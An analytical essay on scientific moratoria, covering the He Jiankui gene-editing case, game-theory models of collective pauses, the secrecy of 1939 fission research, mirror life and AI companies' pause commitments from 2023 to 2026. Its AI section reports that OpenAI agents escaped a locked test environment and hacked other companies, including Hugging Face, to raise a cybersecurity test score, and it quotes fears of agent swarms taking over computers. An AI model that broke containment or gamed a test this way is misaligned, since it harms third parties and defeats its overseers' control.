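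Scientists could also impose their own penalties. Greely wanted colleagues to shun He Jiankui, journals to reject his papers and funders to refuse him money, so that ambitious scientists would see such an experiment as "a suicidal career move". Greely cited Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who lost positions and grants after carrying out unapproved gene therapy trials in 1980 and whose career never recovered. But Greely worried that organised ostracism could turn into something like McCarthyism, and thought individual scientists should decide for themselves whether to deal with He Jiankui.

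These penalties came too late to prevent the births. The scientific consensus had given no one a way to detect the trial or the power to stop it. The 1974 letter had the same gaps, but a biologist who broke that pause could hardly have published the result. He Jiankui, by contrast, wanted publicity. In his ethics application he compared his project with in vitro fertilisation, which had won a Nobel Prize, and Greely believes he expected people to hail him as a hero.

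He was also less dependent on the people who disapproved. Unlike the NIH-funded biologists of 1974, he ran companies and had set up his laboratory with a reported $6 million from a Shenzhen talent-recruitment scheme. And one person was enough to defeat the consensus, because the scientists of 2015 had hoped to put off the first edited pregnancy carried to term. The 1974 pause could have survived a few breaches, since running one of the deferred experiments would probably have done no harm.

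### The call of March 2019

The summit's organisers condemned the experiment but did not call for a ban. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), they judged germline editing still too risky for clinical trials, but said it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards such trials, meaning the standards of evidence, skill and conduct that researchers would have to meet. Greely criticised them for dropping the 2015 committee's requirement of broad societal consensus just when the public had most reason to distrust scientists.

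On 13 March 2019, eighteen scientists and bioethicists from seven countries published a commentary in *Nature* calling for a global moratorium. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who had helped develop CRISPR, and Paul Berg. If the *Science* article of March 2015 counts as the first alarm, the call came four years later, compared with thirteen months for recombinant DNA. Researchers had spent those years describing the conditions for going ahead.

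The signatories asked governments to pledge not to allow any clinical use of germline editing for a fixed period, and suggested five years. After that, each country could decide for itself whether to allow a particular use, but it would first have to give public notice, consult internationally, assess openly whether the use was justified and establish that its own people broadly supported it (Cohen, *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*; Center for Genetics and Society, *One Week Later*). The signatories suggested two years for these deliberations. They also proposed an international coordinating body, perhaps under the WHO, to discuss countries' plans.

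*Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* (Getz and Dellaire, 2019) explains that the halt applied only to implanting edited embryos or creating children from edited eggs or sperm. Laboratory research could continue, so Time was wrong to report that researchers and nations would suspend studies of human germline editing. Treatments that edit a patient's other cells, which do not pass changes to descendants, could also continue.

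After one scientist had ignored his colleagues, it made sense to address governments, which can license clinics, inspect them and prosecute. But governments take longer to persuade than scientists, and the signatories had no way to hold them to a pledge. "There's no way we can legally drag a country to jail for violating something," said Eric Lander, a co-author, who expected international disapproval to enforce the pledges.

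### The argument over the word "moratorium"

The NIH's director, Francis Collins, endorsed the call in the same issue of *Nature*. Time quotes him asking for a chance to consider the consequences for society without "any more rogue eruptions of experiments". The NIH is the largest funder of biomedical research, but its support mattered less than it had in 1974 or 2012 because few people who might make a gene-edited baby needed its money.

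Baltimore opposed the moratorium, which Berg supported. He agreed that germline editing was not yet safe or medically justified, but hoped it would one day spare people from disease. He called a ban "draconian" and complained that the signatories were turning the issue into a matter of semantics. George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, had argued at the Hong Kong summit for starting to outline a pathway to clinical use. He hoped scientists and clinicians could agree on what was permissible, so that anyone who broke the rules would stand out.

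Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, thought national laws already amounted to a global ban, and feared that a formal moratorium might cut off money for important research. The long halt in American funding for in vitro fertilisation research gives some support to that fear. Jin-Soo Kim of Seoul National University, who had helped organise the Hong Kong summit, believed that thoroughly investigating He Jiankui and then punishing him would do more than a moratorium to prevent irresponsible editing.

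Greely called the demands for a moratorium partly "political theater", because most countries where the work was possible already banned it. But he thought accepting the word "moratorium" could be a good tactical move, because it might help scientists regain public trust. Lander found the argument over the word boring and wanted people to focus on what would happen next.

The signatories hoped that a moratorium would prevent another surprise like He Jiankui's, according to MIT Technology Review. Charo doubted that a different recommendation from the 2017 committee would have changed his mind, and she is probably right that no wording would have. But a public pledge by the Chinese government might have helped by giving colleagues who knew about the trial an obvious authority to inform and making it harder for them to treat the matter as a private disagreement about ethics.

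### What governments did next

In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, said he wanted to implant embryos with edits to the same gene He Jiankui had chosen. Rebrikov later turned to a gene linked to inherited deafness and said he would seek official approval first. That October, Russia's health ministry said it was too early to permit such work, and there is no public evidence that he went ahead. Officials had time to refuse because Rebrikov, unlike He Jiankui, announced his plans before starting a pregnancy.

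In China, ethicists writing in *Nature* in May 2019 proposed reforms that included registering and monitoring research, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. A criminal law amendment that took effect on 1 March 2021 made implanting a gene-edited human embryo a specific offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

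The Chinese amendment took effect just under two years after the March 2019 call, almost the same interval as for recombinant DNA. This is mostly a coincidence, because Chinese legislators were responding to a scandal and would very likely have acted even if nobody had called for a moratorium.

The WHO committee first met less than four months after the news and called for a registry of gene-editing research in humans. A registry helps only if people use it truthfully. In this case, one revealed the trial by accident, when He Jiankui entered it himself and a journalist read the entry.

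A third international summit met in London in March 2023. Its organising committee said heritable editing remained "unacceptable at this time" and that nobody should use it until it met reasonable standards of safety and efficacy, had legal approval and was rigorously overseen. This was firmer than the 2018 talk of a pathway, but the organisers again set no fixed period and asked for no pledges. Governments had not made the joint commitment requested in 2019, so the proposed five-year period had never begun.

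### The ten-year call and the start-ups

In May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* dates the statement's publication in ISCT's journal, *Cytotherapy*, to 21 May, and the organisations issued a press release six days later. The statement had no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* noted, but the organisations hoped it would guide legislators.

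The gene and cell therapy organizations were more specific about enforcement than the scientists of 2015 or 2019. According to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), they wanted stronger legal prohibitions, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to the equipment and materials for it. These measures would make a breach harder and less rewarding even for someone who did not care what colleagues thought.

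The organisations also had their own reasons to keep to a moratorium, which makes their support more credible. The alliance alone has more than 400 members, many of them companies developing treatments that edit cells in existing patients, and a scandal over gene-edited babies could damage public trust in those treatments. But the organisations had little to give up, since heritable editing was not their members' main business.

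About ten weeks later, in August 2025, a New York start-up then called Manhattan Project became the first company to publicly announce plans to work towards gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). Its co-founder Cathy Tie said she wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency". Undark (2026) reported that two other start-ups, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, had similar aims. In November 2025 the three organisations repeated their call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). They urged regulators, funders, journal editors and scientific societies to deny recognition to anyone pursuing heritable editing outside established rules, and asked governments to prevent patients from travelling abroad for it.

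Two of the three start-ups closed. Tie's company, by then renamed Manhattan Genomics, shut down abruptly soon after presenting its scientific advisers in October 2025, and Bootstrap Bio stopped operating late that year. A Wired report, reproduced in part by the Center for Genetics and Society, attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict. The call for a moratorium may have made investors more cautious, but no evidence shows that it caused either closure.

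Tie, once married to He Jiankui, launched another company, Origin Genomics, on 19 March 2026. The headline of a Guardian profile that May gives her view of the field's future: *'There is no way to stop this'* (Kleeman, 2026). In September the company was testing its technology on cells in New York. It wants to prove that the potential benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

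So far, national law has restricted these companies more clearly than scientific disapproval has. The US Food and Drug Administration cannot review trials of embryo editing, so a company cannot lawfully start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States. NPR reported in 2025 that some observers thought this could change under the Trump administration, which favours deregulation and supports reproductive technology. Preventive has been looking for places with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*. The company says it is doing only preclinical research. He Jiankui considered the same strategy in 2017, when he asked an American consultant to find investors for a "genetic medical tourism" business in China or Thailand.

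Scientists also disagree about what their consensus covers. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using base editing, a gentler method than cutting DNA with CRISPR, to change two sites in the genomes of single-cell human embryos. The team did not start any pregnancies. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reports that the genome-editing researcher Alexis Komor thought Egli's team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement". But the 2015 committee had expressly supported laboratory research on embryos, and the 2019 signatories had not asked to restrict it. If such an agreement existed, it went further than either group had asked in writing, and researchers could hardly be expected to know its limits.

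The only publicly documented births from edited embryos are the three children from He Jiankui's trial: the twins and a third baby from the second pregnancy, whose birth Chinese authorities confirmed when they announced his sentence. Eight years without another known case suggests that prison, national laws and the remaining technical problems have discouraged most people who might have tried. But the first births became public because He Jiankui wanted recognition and had filed his trial in a registry. A clinic that wanted only paying customers would have good reason to avoid both publicity and registration.

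## When competitors stop together: incentives, numbers and holdouts

A single scientist broke the consensus against creating gene-edited babies, whereas the competing laboratories of 1974 and 2012 kept to their pauses, as far as anyone knows. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's choices, helps explain the difference. We can also use it to work out how much competitors must trust one another before stopping makes sense.

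### Two kinds of competition

In an assurance game, each competitor prefers to stop if the others do, and continues only out of fear that they won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, each prefers to continue whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone stopped. Believable promises can produce a pause in an assurance game, but they don't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a competitor who believes the others will stop can still gain by continuing.

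People easily confuse a prisoner's dilemma with an assurance game when they talk about AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from the summer of 2026, explains the dilemma by saying that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. Both statements are equally true of an assurance game. The games differ in whether a company would rather be one of several that have stopped or the only one still going. Public statements don't settle which it prefers, because a company that intended to race ahead would also say that it would stop if its rivals did, in the hope that they would stop.

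### How much trust a pause needs

Suppose that each participant's result depends on its own choice and on whether all its rivals stop.

| | All rivals stop | Any rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Participant stops | gains S | loses L |
| Participant continues | gains T | gets 0 |

S, T and L cover everything the participant cares about, including safety, money and scientific credit. For simplicity, we assume that a single rival who continues is enough to spoil the pause.

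Let p be the chance that all the rivals hold. On average, stopping is worth pS − (1 − p)L and continuing is worth pT. Stopping is therefore at least as good when

p ≥ L / (S + L − T)

This threshold is below 1 only if S exceeds T, the same condition that separates an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma. If S is 10, T is 4 and L is 6, the threshold is 6/12, so a participant should stop if there is at least a 50 per cent chance that all its rivals will. If T is 12 instead, the formula gives 1.5, which is higher than any probability can be, so no promise from rivals would justify stopping.

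The required trust also depends on the number of participants. If each rival decides independently, the chance that all of them hold is the chance that one holds, multiplied by itself once for every further rival. To reach 50 per cent overall, each rival must be this reliable:

| Participants | Rivals each one faces | Reliability needed from each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71% |
| 6 | 5 | 87% |
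| 40 | 39 | 98% |

The payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones in any of these cases, but the pattern holds for other values too. About forty influenza researchers joined the 2012 pause, even though this pattern seems to make large voluntary pauses almost hopeless.

The researchers probably had little to lose from a sixty-day pause, since the two leading groups had already done their experiments. When L is zero, the threshold is also zero, and anyone who prefers a shared pause to a private lead should stop, however unreliable the others seem. The researchers had also signed their names in public, so they would have lost their reputation in a small field if they had broken the pause.

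They also did not decide independently, because their main funder, the NIH, had backed the pause. When one funder can hold a whole group to its promise, the chance that every member keeps it is roughly the chance that the funder keeps insisting on it, so it hardly matters whether the group has six members or forty.

### The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

In 1939, physicists faced a similar choice about publishing research on fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each split releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it starts a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep these findings from Nazi Germany. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs his campaign from letters, cables and interviews.

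On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was also studying fission, mainly to explain a cable that he might send later. The letter was more tentative than Szilard recalled in reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, where he remembered telling Joliot-Curie that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. When no cable came, the French assumed that he had dropped the idea. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie two days after Szilard and did not mention secrecy. In mid-March the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

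Szilard and his friends tried again on 31 March. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled Joliot-Curie's colleague Hans Halban that the Columbia physicists had agreed to delay their papers, and asked whether the French would do the same. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promptly agreed to support the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. Eugene Wigner, another ally of Szilard's, wrote to Britain that American scientists were willing to hold back but worried about losing out if others published, which is how people reason in an assurance game.

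Joliot-Curie gave his final refusal on 7 April, a week after the cable. He disliked secrecy in principle, and his group doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement promoted, as far as they knew, by only two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose both the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. In the model's terms, they thought p was low and L was high. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have raised p. But the French believed that a bomb was many years away and that copies of secret papers would reach Germany anyway, so they also thought S was small. Even firm promises from every other laboratory might not have changed their minds.

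They also overestimated the competition, believing that physicists everywhere were hard at work on the question when only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. With the illustrative payoffs, a group with one rival needs that rival to be 50 per cent reliable, while a group that believes it has nine needs each to be about 93 per cent reliable.

One refusal ended the attempt. George Pegram had to decide whether the Columbia physicists should keep waiting to publish. He did not know how much support Szilard and his friends had gathered, and he concluded that secrecy was hopeless. On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Germany wrote to their government about it.

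A second attempt succeeded in the summer of 1940, about fifteen months after Weisskopf's cable. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He and other physicists then decided which to withhold. Within a few weeks they controlled everything American laboratories published on fission, without government help.

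Several things had changed. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so authors gave up less by agreeing. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office, which made the plan hard to evade. Breit also needed only Americans to agree, because scientists in France, Britain and Germany had stopped publishing such work when war broke out. The fall of France made the danger seem much more real. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

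The secrecy may have affected the war. In the spring of 1940 Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and would therefore work well in a reactor. Pegram asked a reluctant Fermi not to publish the result. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon was unsuitable, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. But in June *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley that described the first step towards making plutonium. Its two authors had not noticed the connection with fission, so better incentives to keep quiet would not have stopped them from publishing.

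### What biologists have agreed about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but living things overwhelmingly use only one. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check, so it could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. Nobody has made one. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) still called such organisms hypothetical.

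A few years ago, scientists were keen to try making mirror life. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to find exciting ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and settled on mirror bacteria as a strong candidate, according to the MIT Technology Review article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The foundation awarded a grant for mirror cells that year, worth $3 million according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* and $4 million according to Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*.

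In December 2024 some of the recipients joined other scientists in warning against the idea. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria not be allowed and that funders publicly refuse to support it. They also wanted to stop anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. But they asked for no new restrictions on making other mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs, and wanted much of the research on synthetic cells to continue. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that the 38 authors worked in nine countries, including China, India and Brazil.

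The authors recommended a policy but, unlike the influenza researchers, set no period and did not formally commit themselves to stopping anything. However, one of them, Kate Adamala, had turned against a goal she used to work towards, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes the technical report that accompanied the article as a call for a moratorium. But Ireland found "no sign of a moratorium" in February 2026, and in July Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* still treated one as a sensible first step that scientists had yet to take.

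Support has still grown. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an "entreaty" against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, according to Think Global Health. The bar for publishing an entreaty was low. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that the conference produced 27, each endorsed by at least 10 per cent of attendees.

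Several American funders have since said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse. The newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) reports that the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have jointly called for national and international frameworks, because both hold that mirror organisms "should never be created". As of July 2026, no research group was known to be trying to create one.

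This restraint is much easier to explain than the 2012 pause. S is enormous if the danger is real. T is small, and probably negative, because mirror bacteria have few foreseeable uses and whoever made them would share the danger. L is also small, since the technology is probably ten to thirty years away and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without living cells. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage. A biologist who believes the warning has no reason to continue, even if everyone else continues.

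The payoffs look different to someone who doubts the danger or wants to cause harm. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion is not strong and that several common antibiotics should still work. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that prevention must account for every capable actor, not just adversaries, and that the United States should engage China in particular. It considers secrecy infeasible because the materials and skills are available around the world, so Breit's method would not work here.

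Scientists also disagree about how far research towards mirror life should go. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell, could make it easier to manufacture mirror molecules but would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would rather nobody made one, though he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 authors, wants a line well short of a living bacterium, because a line just before disaster leaves no room for error. He is right about the safety margin, but an earlier line rules out more useful work, which raises T for the people who would have to give that work up. The organisers of the 1974 pause avoided this problem by leaving the most attractive experiments out of their request.

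### What makes continuing less attractive

When promises are not enough, somebody can make continuing costly. Suppose that anyone who continues pays a penalty F, whatever the others do. The condition for stopping becomes

p ≥ (L − F) / (S + L − T)

With the original payoffs, a penalty of 3 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. The effect is greater in the prisoner's dilemma, where the same penalty reduces T, the payoff from continuing alone, from 12 to 9. That is less than the 10 from stopping together, so the participants are now in an assurance game with a threshold of 0.75. A penalty above 6, the value of L, makes stopping the better choice even for someone certain that the others will continue.

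Funders can impose such a penalty most directly, by withholding the next grant, as the NIH could from 1976. Journals can reduce T by refusing to publish anyone who breaks a pause, and reduce L by recording the dates of papers they hold back. Liability raises the expected cost of continuing, but only if injured people can trace the harm to its source and sue.

Scientists who think that one scandal will bring regulation on everybody gain more from a successful pause, which raises S, and have a reason to watch their colleagues. The threat of regulation is a less reliable motive for each individual, who may hope to keep working while others' restraint prevents it.

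None of these pressures affects everyone. Like He Jiankui, the largest AI companies don't depend on research grants. Their investors expect growth, and Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is now tied to hopes for AI, so the people funding the work have strong reasons to want it to continue.

### A work stoppage that starts only when enough people sign

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online proposal from 2026, is aimed at employees, while most plans for an AI pause address companies or governments. Each signatory would pledge to pause work on making AI models more capable. The pause would last at least K months and would begin only if at least N employees at every frontier company signed the same pledge. The proposal leaves both numbers open. Its initial list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.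 Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

The organisers would first survey employees on whether any version of the pledge was acceptable. If one was, they would build a website to collect signatures under real names and check where each person worked. They would publish a running total for each company, without naming the companies, and reveal the signatories' names only if every total reached N.

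The pledge's main attraction is that nobody has to go first, because nobody stops until the totals show that enough people at every company have promised to. In the model, by contrast, a participant loses L by stopping while a rival continues, and has to guess the odds of that happening. Running totals would also have helped in April 1939, when Pegram gave up on secrecy without knowing who else had agreed to it. Even a pledge that never took effect would show how many researchers were prepared to risk something for a slowdown, which is stronger evidence of concern than a signature on an open letter.

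Requiring every company to take part protects employees from slowing only their own employer, but it also lets any one company's workforce block the stoppage. If each of the seven had an independent 90 per cent chance of reaching N, the stoppage would have a 48 per cent chance of starting. The real odds are probably much worse, because researchers at Chinese companies may face government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs. Leaving those companies out would make the condition easier to meet, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign.

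The pledge also does little about an employee's personal losses. A researcher who walks out can be dismissed even if thousands of others do too, and may have no savings. Dismissed staff on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The influenza researchers stopped with their main funder's support, whereas these signatories might be defying theirs. Nothing would force them to walk out when the time came, so p would still matter. A hardship fund and legal help might increase participation more than a well-chosen N.

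The proposal cites mirror life as partial inspiration and calls it a moratorium in which researchers agreed to halt work they had pioneered. That overstates what the biologists agreed to, and the comparison is weak in any case. Mirror bacteria would offer almost nothing that chemists can't get in other ways, while AI researchers would be giving up well-paid work on a product with enormous commercial value.

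It is also uncertain how much a walkout would slow development. One commenter on the proposal argued that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, and estimated that less trustworthy companies were only two to five months behind the leaders. On that estimate, a year-long stoppage that left out one of those companies could give it the lead. The proposal's author replied that companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that a walkout might not be able to have a major impact for much longer. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. A company in that position could continue some of its work with far fewer people.

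The organisers would also have to confirm where people worked without alerting their employers, and the author knows of no risk-free way to do this. Many employees already prefer not to sign by name. In July 2026 staff of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* attributes the letter's success partly to the fact that it distinguished preparing for a slowdown from demanding one immediately. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the public list made on 28 July, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, even though the letter did not ask them to stop working. Under the pledge, employers would learn the names just as the stoppage began.

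## What AI companies have done when asked to slow down, 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. The letter specified an activity and a minimum period, so it was a proper call for a moratorium, but no company observed it. The institute's *Statement* (2026) says the letter "was not heeded". Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July.

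The biologists who called for the 1974 pause could have done the experiments themselves, but most signers of the 2023 letter worked outside the leading AI companies and had no comparable work of their own to stop. The people who ran those companies weren't persuaded. Park quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who complained in 2023 that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause".

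Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A company that believed this would have refused to stop even if it had trusted all its rivals, much as the French physicists of 1939 saw little benefit in secrecy.

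### Promises to stop at a danger threshold

Companies were more willing to promise a halt that depended on their own tests. Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to start training any model until it could be certain its safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, grades how dangerous a model's abilities are. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the highest grade, "critical", until it can build better controls, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Neither promise depended on anyone else's agreement, but each company could rewrite its promise and judged for itself whether it had reached the threshold.

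Anthropic rewrote its promise in February 2026 and dropped the central commitment, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while competitors continued. The company now promises to be transparent and to match its rivals' safety efforts.

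Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation, when it is ahead. It must then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or has used up its lead. The appendix containing this promise is quoted in a reader's comment on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a short story on the forum LessWrong.

This revised promise commits Anthropic to stop alone only when it would lose little by stopping, which in the game-theory model means when L is small. A company two months ahead of its rivals can spend two months on safety without falling behind. The promise is realistic about competition, but it offers the least protection in a close race, when a company that stops would fall behind and companies are most tempted to cut corners.

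### Anthropic's offer of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models. The company thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down or temporarily pausing. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were systems for checking that others had really stopped, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Fudan University and several headlines described the essay as a call for the major laboratories to slow down or pause, which is stronger than its actual wording.

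Neither condition was met, because the checking systems did not exist and no rival had stopped. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause would need rules for starting and ending it and someone to apply them, but it proposed no scope, starting date or condition for lifting it. Its offer was conditional, unlike the 1974 biologists' request, which others could comply with the same day.

Anthropic explained why it would not pause first. It argued that a company could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change which company led. A developer that continued while others paused could take the lead, and if the least cautious developers caught up, everyone might be less safe.

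Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that companies' growing recognition of the need to slow down "should give everyone hope". Others doubted Anthropic's sincerity. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). He also saw no chance of a slowdown because he thought Musk would never agree to one, even leaving China aside. There is no public record of any rival stopping work in response to the essay.

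### How OpenAI came to halt its own training

The requests had not led OpenAI to pause its own model training, but Altman said an accidental breach had forced it to, according to Axios. On 21 July the company disclosed that some of its agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

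At first the company gave few details, saying that it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", in OpenAI's words. It published a fuller account on 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which lists several separate halts:

- OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then reviewed the jobs one by one.
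- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well.
- It put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. That run was still waiting on 18 August.

OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and testing, partly to gather the evidence it wanted before starting the large run. It therefore halted only part of its work, as the biologists did in 1974. Unlike them, it stopped work already under way, which it said came at great cost.

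On 7 August the company determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, the level at which it had pledged in its Preparedness Framework to pause development. It continued some of Astra's training and testing under its strictest security, but many other jobs had to wait until engineers could move them to equally secure systems.

OpenAI stopped only the work that lacked the controls. That is a defensible reading of a promise to pause until better controls exist, but most people would expect much more from a promise to pause development. By November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was scoring a public model called GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least some of the paused work had evidently resumed within about three months.

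### The employees' request

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. In it, staff of the leading companies asked for tools to slow AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", though they wanted to be able to have one later.

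The letter had support at the top. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. thezvi reproduces an early count by company:

| Company | Signatories | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

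The shares are rough, because the employee numbers came from LinkedIn. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was the one leading developer conspicuously missing.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the signatories had played down the danger. He objected to their writing that society "may need" to buy time, and doubted that security measures would restrain a self-improving AI. thezvi replied that the vague wording was deliberate and had allowed so many people to sign.

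Both are probably right. The organisers of the 1974 pause also asked only for what people would accept, but researchers who complied had to put off experiments. Employees could sign the 2026 letter without changing their work. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies were worried, but weak evidence of whether they would stop.

### September: a plan, friendly replies and another halt

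By 9 September OpenAI was publicly asking for a slower race (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Three days later Amodei published his first essay on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over a large share of the internet's computers.

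Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Nolan (2026) reported that commitment the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The second step would need government help, partly because some forms of cooperation between competitors raise legal problems. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

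His rivals endorsed the plan. Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Musk also responded favourably, despite Giansiracusa's prediction in June. But the plan did not require them to stop anything immediately.

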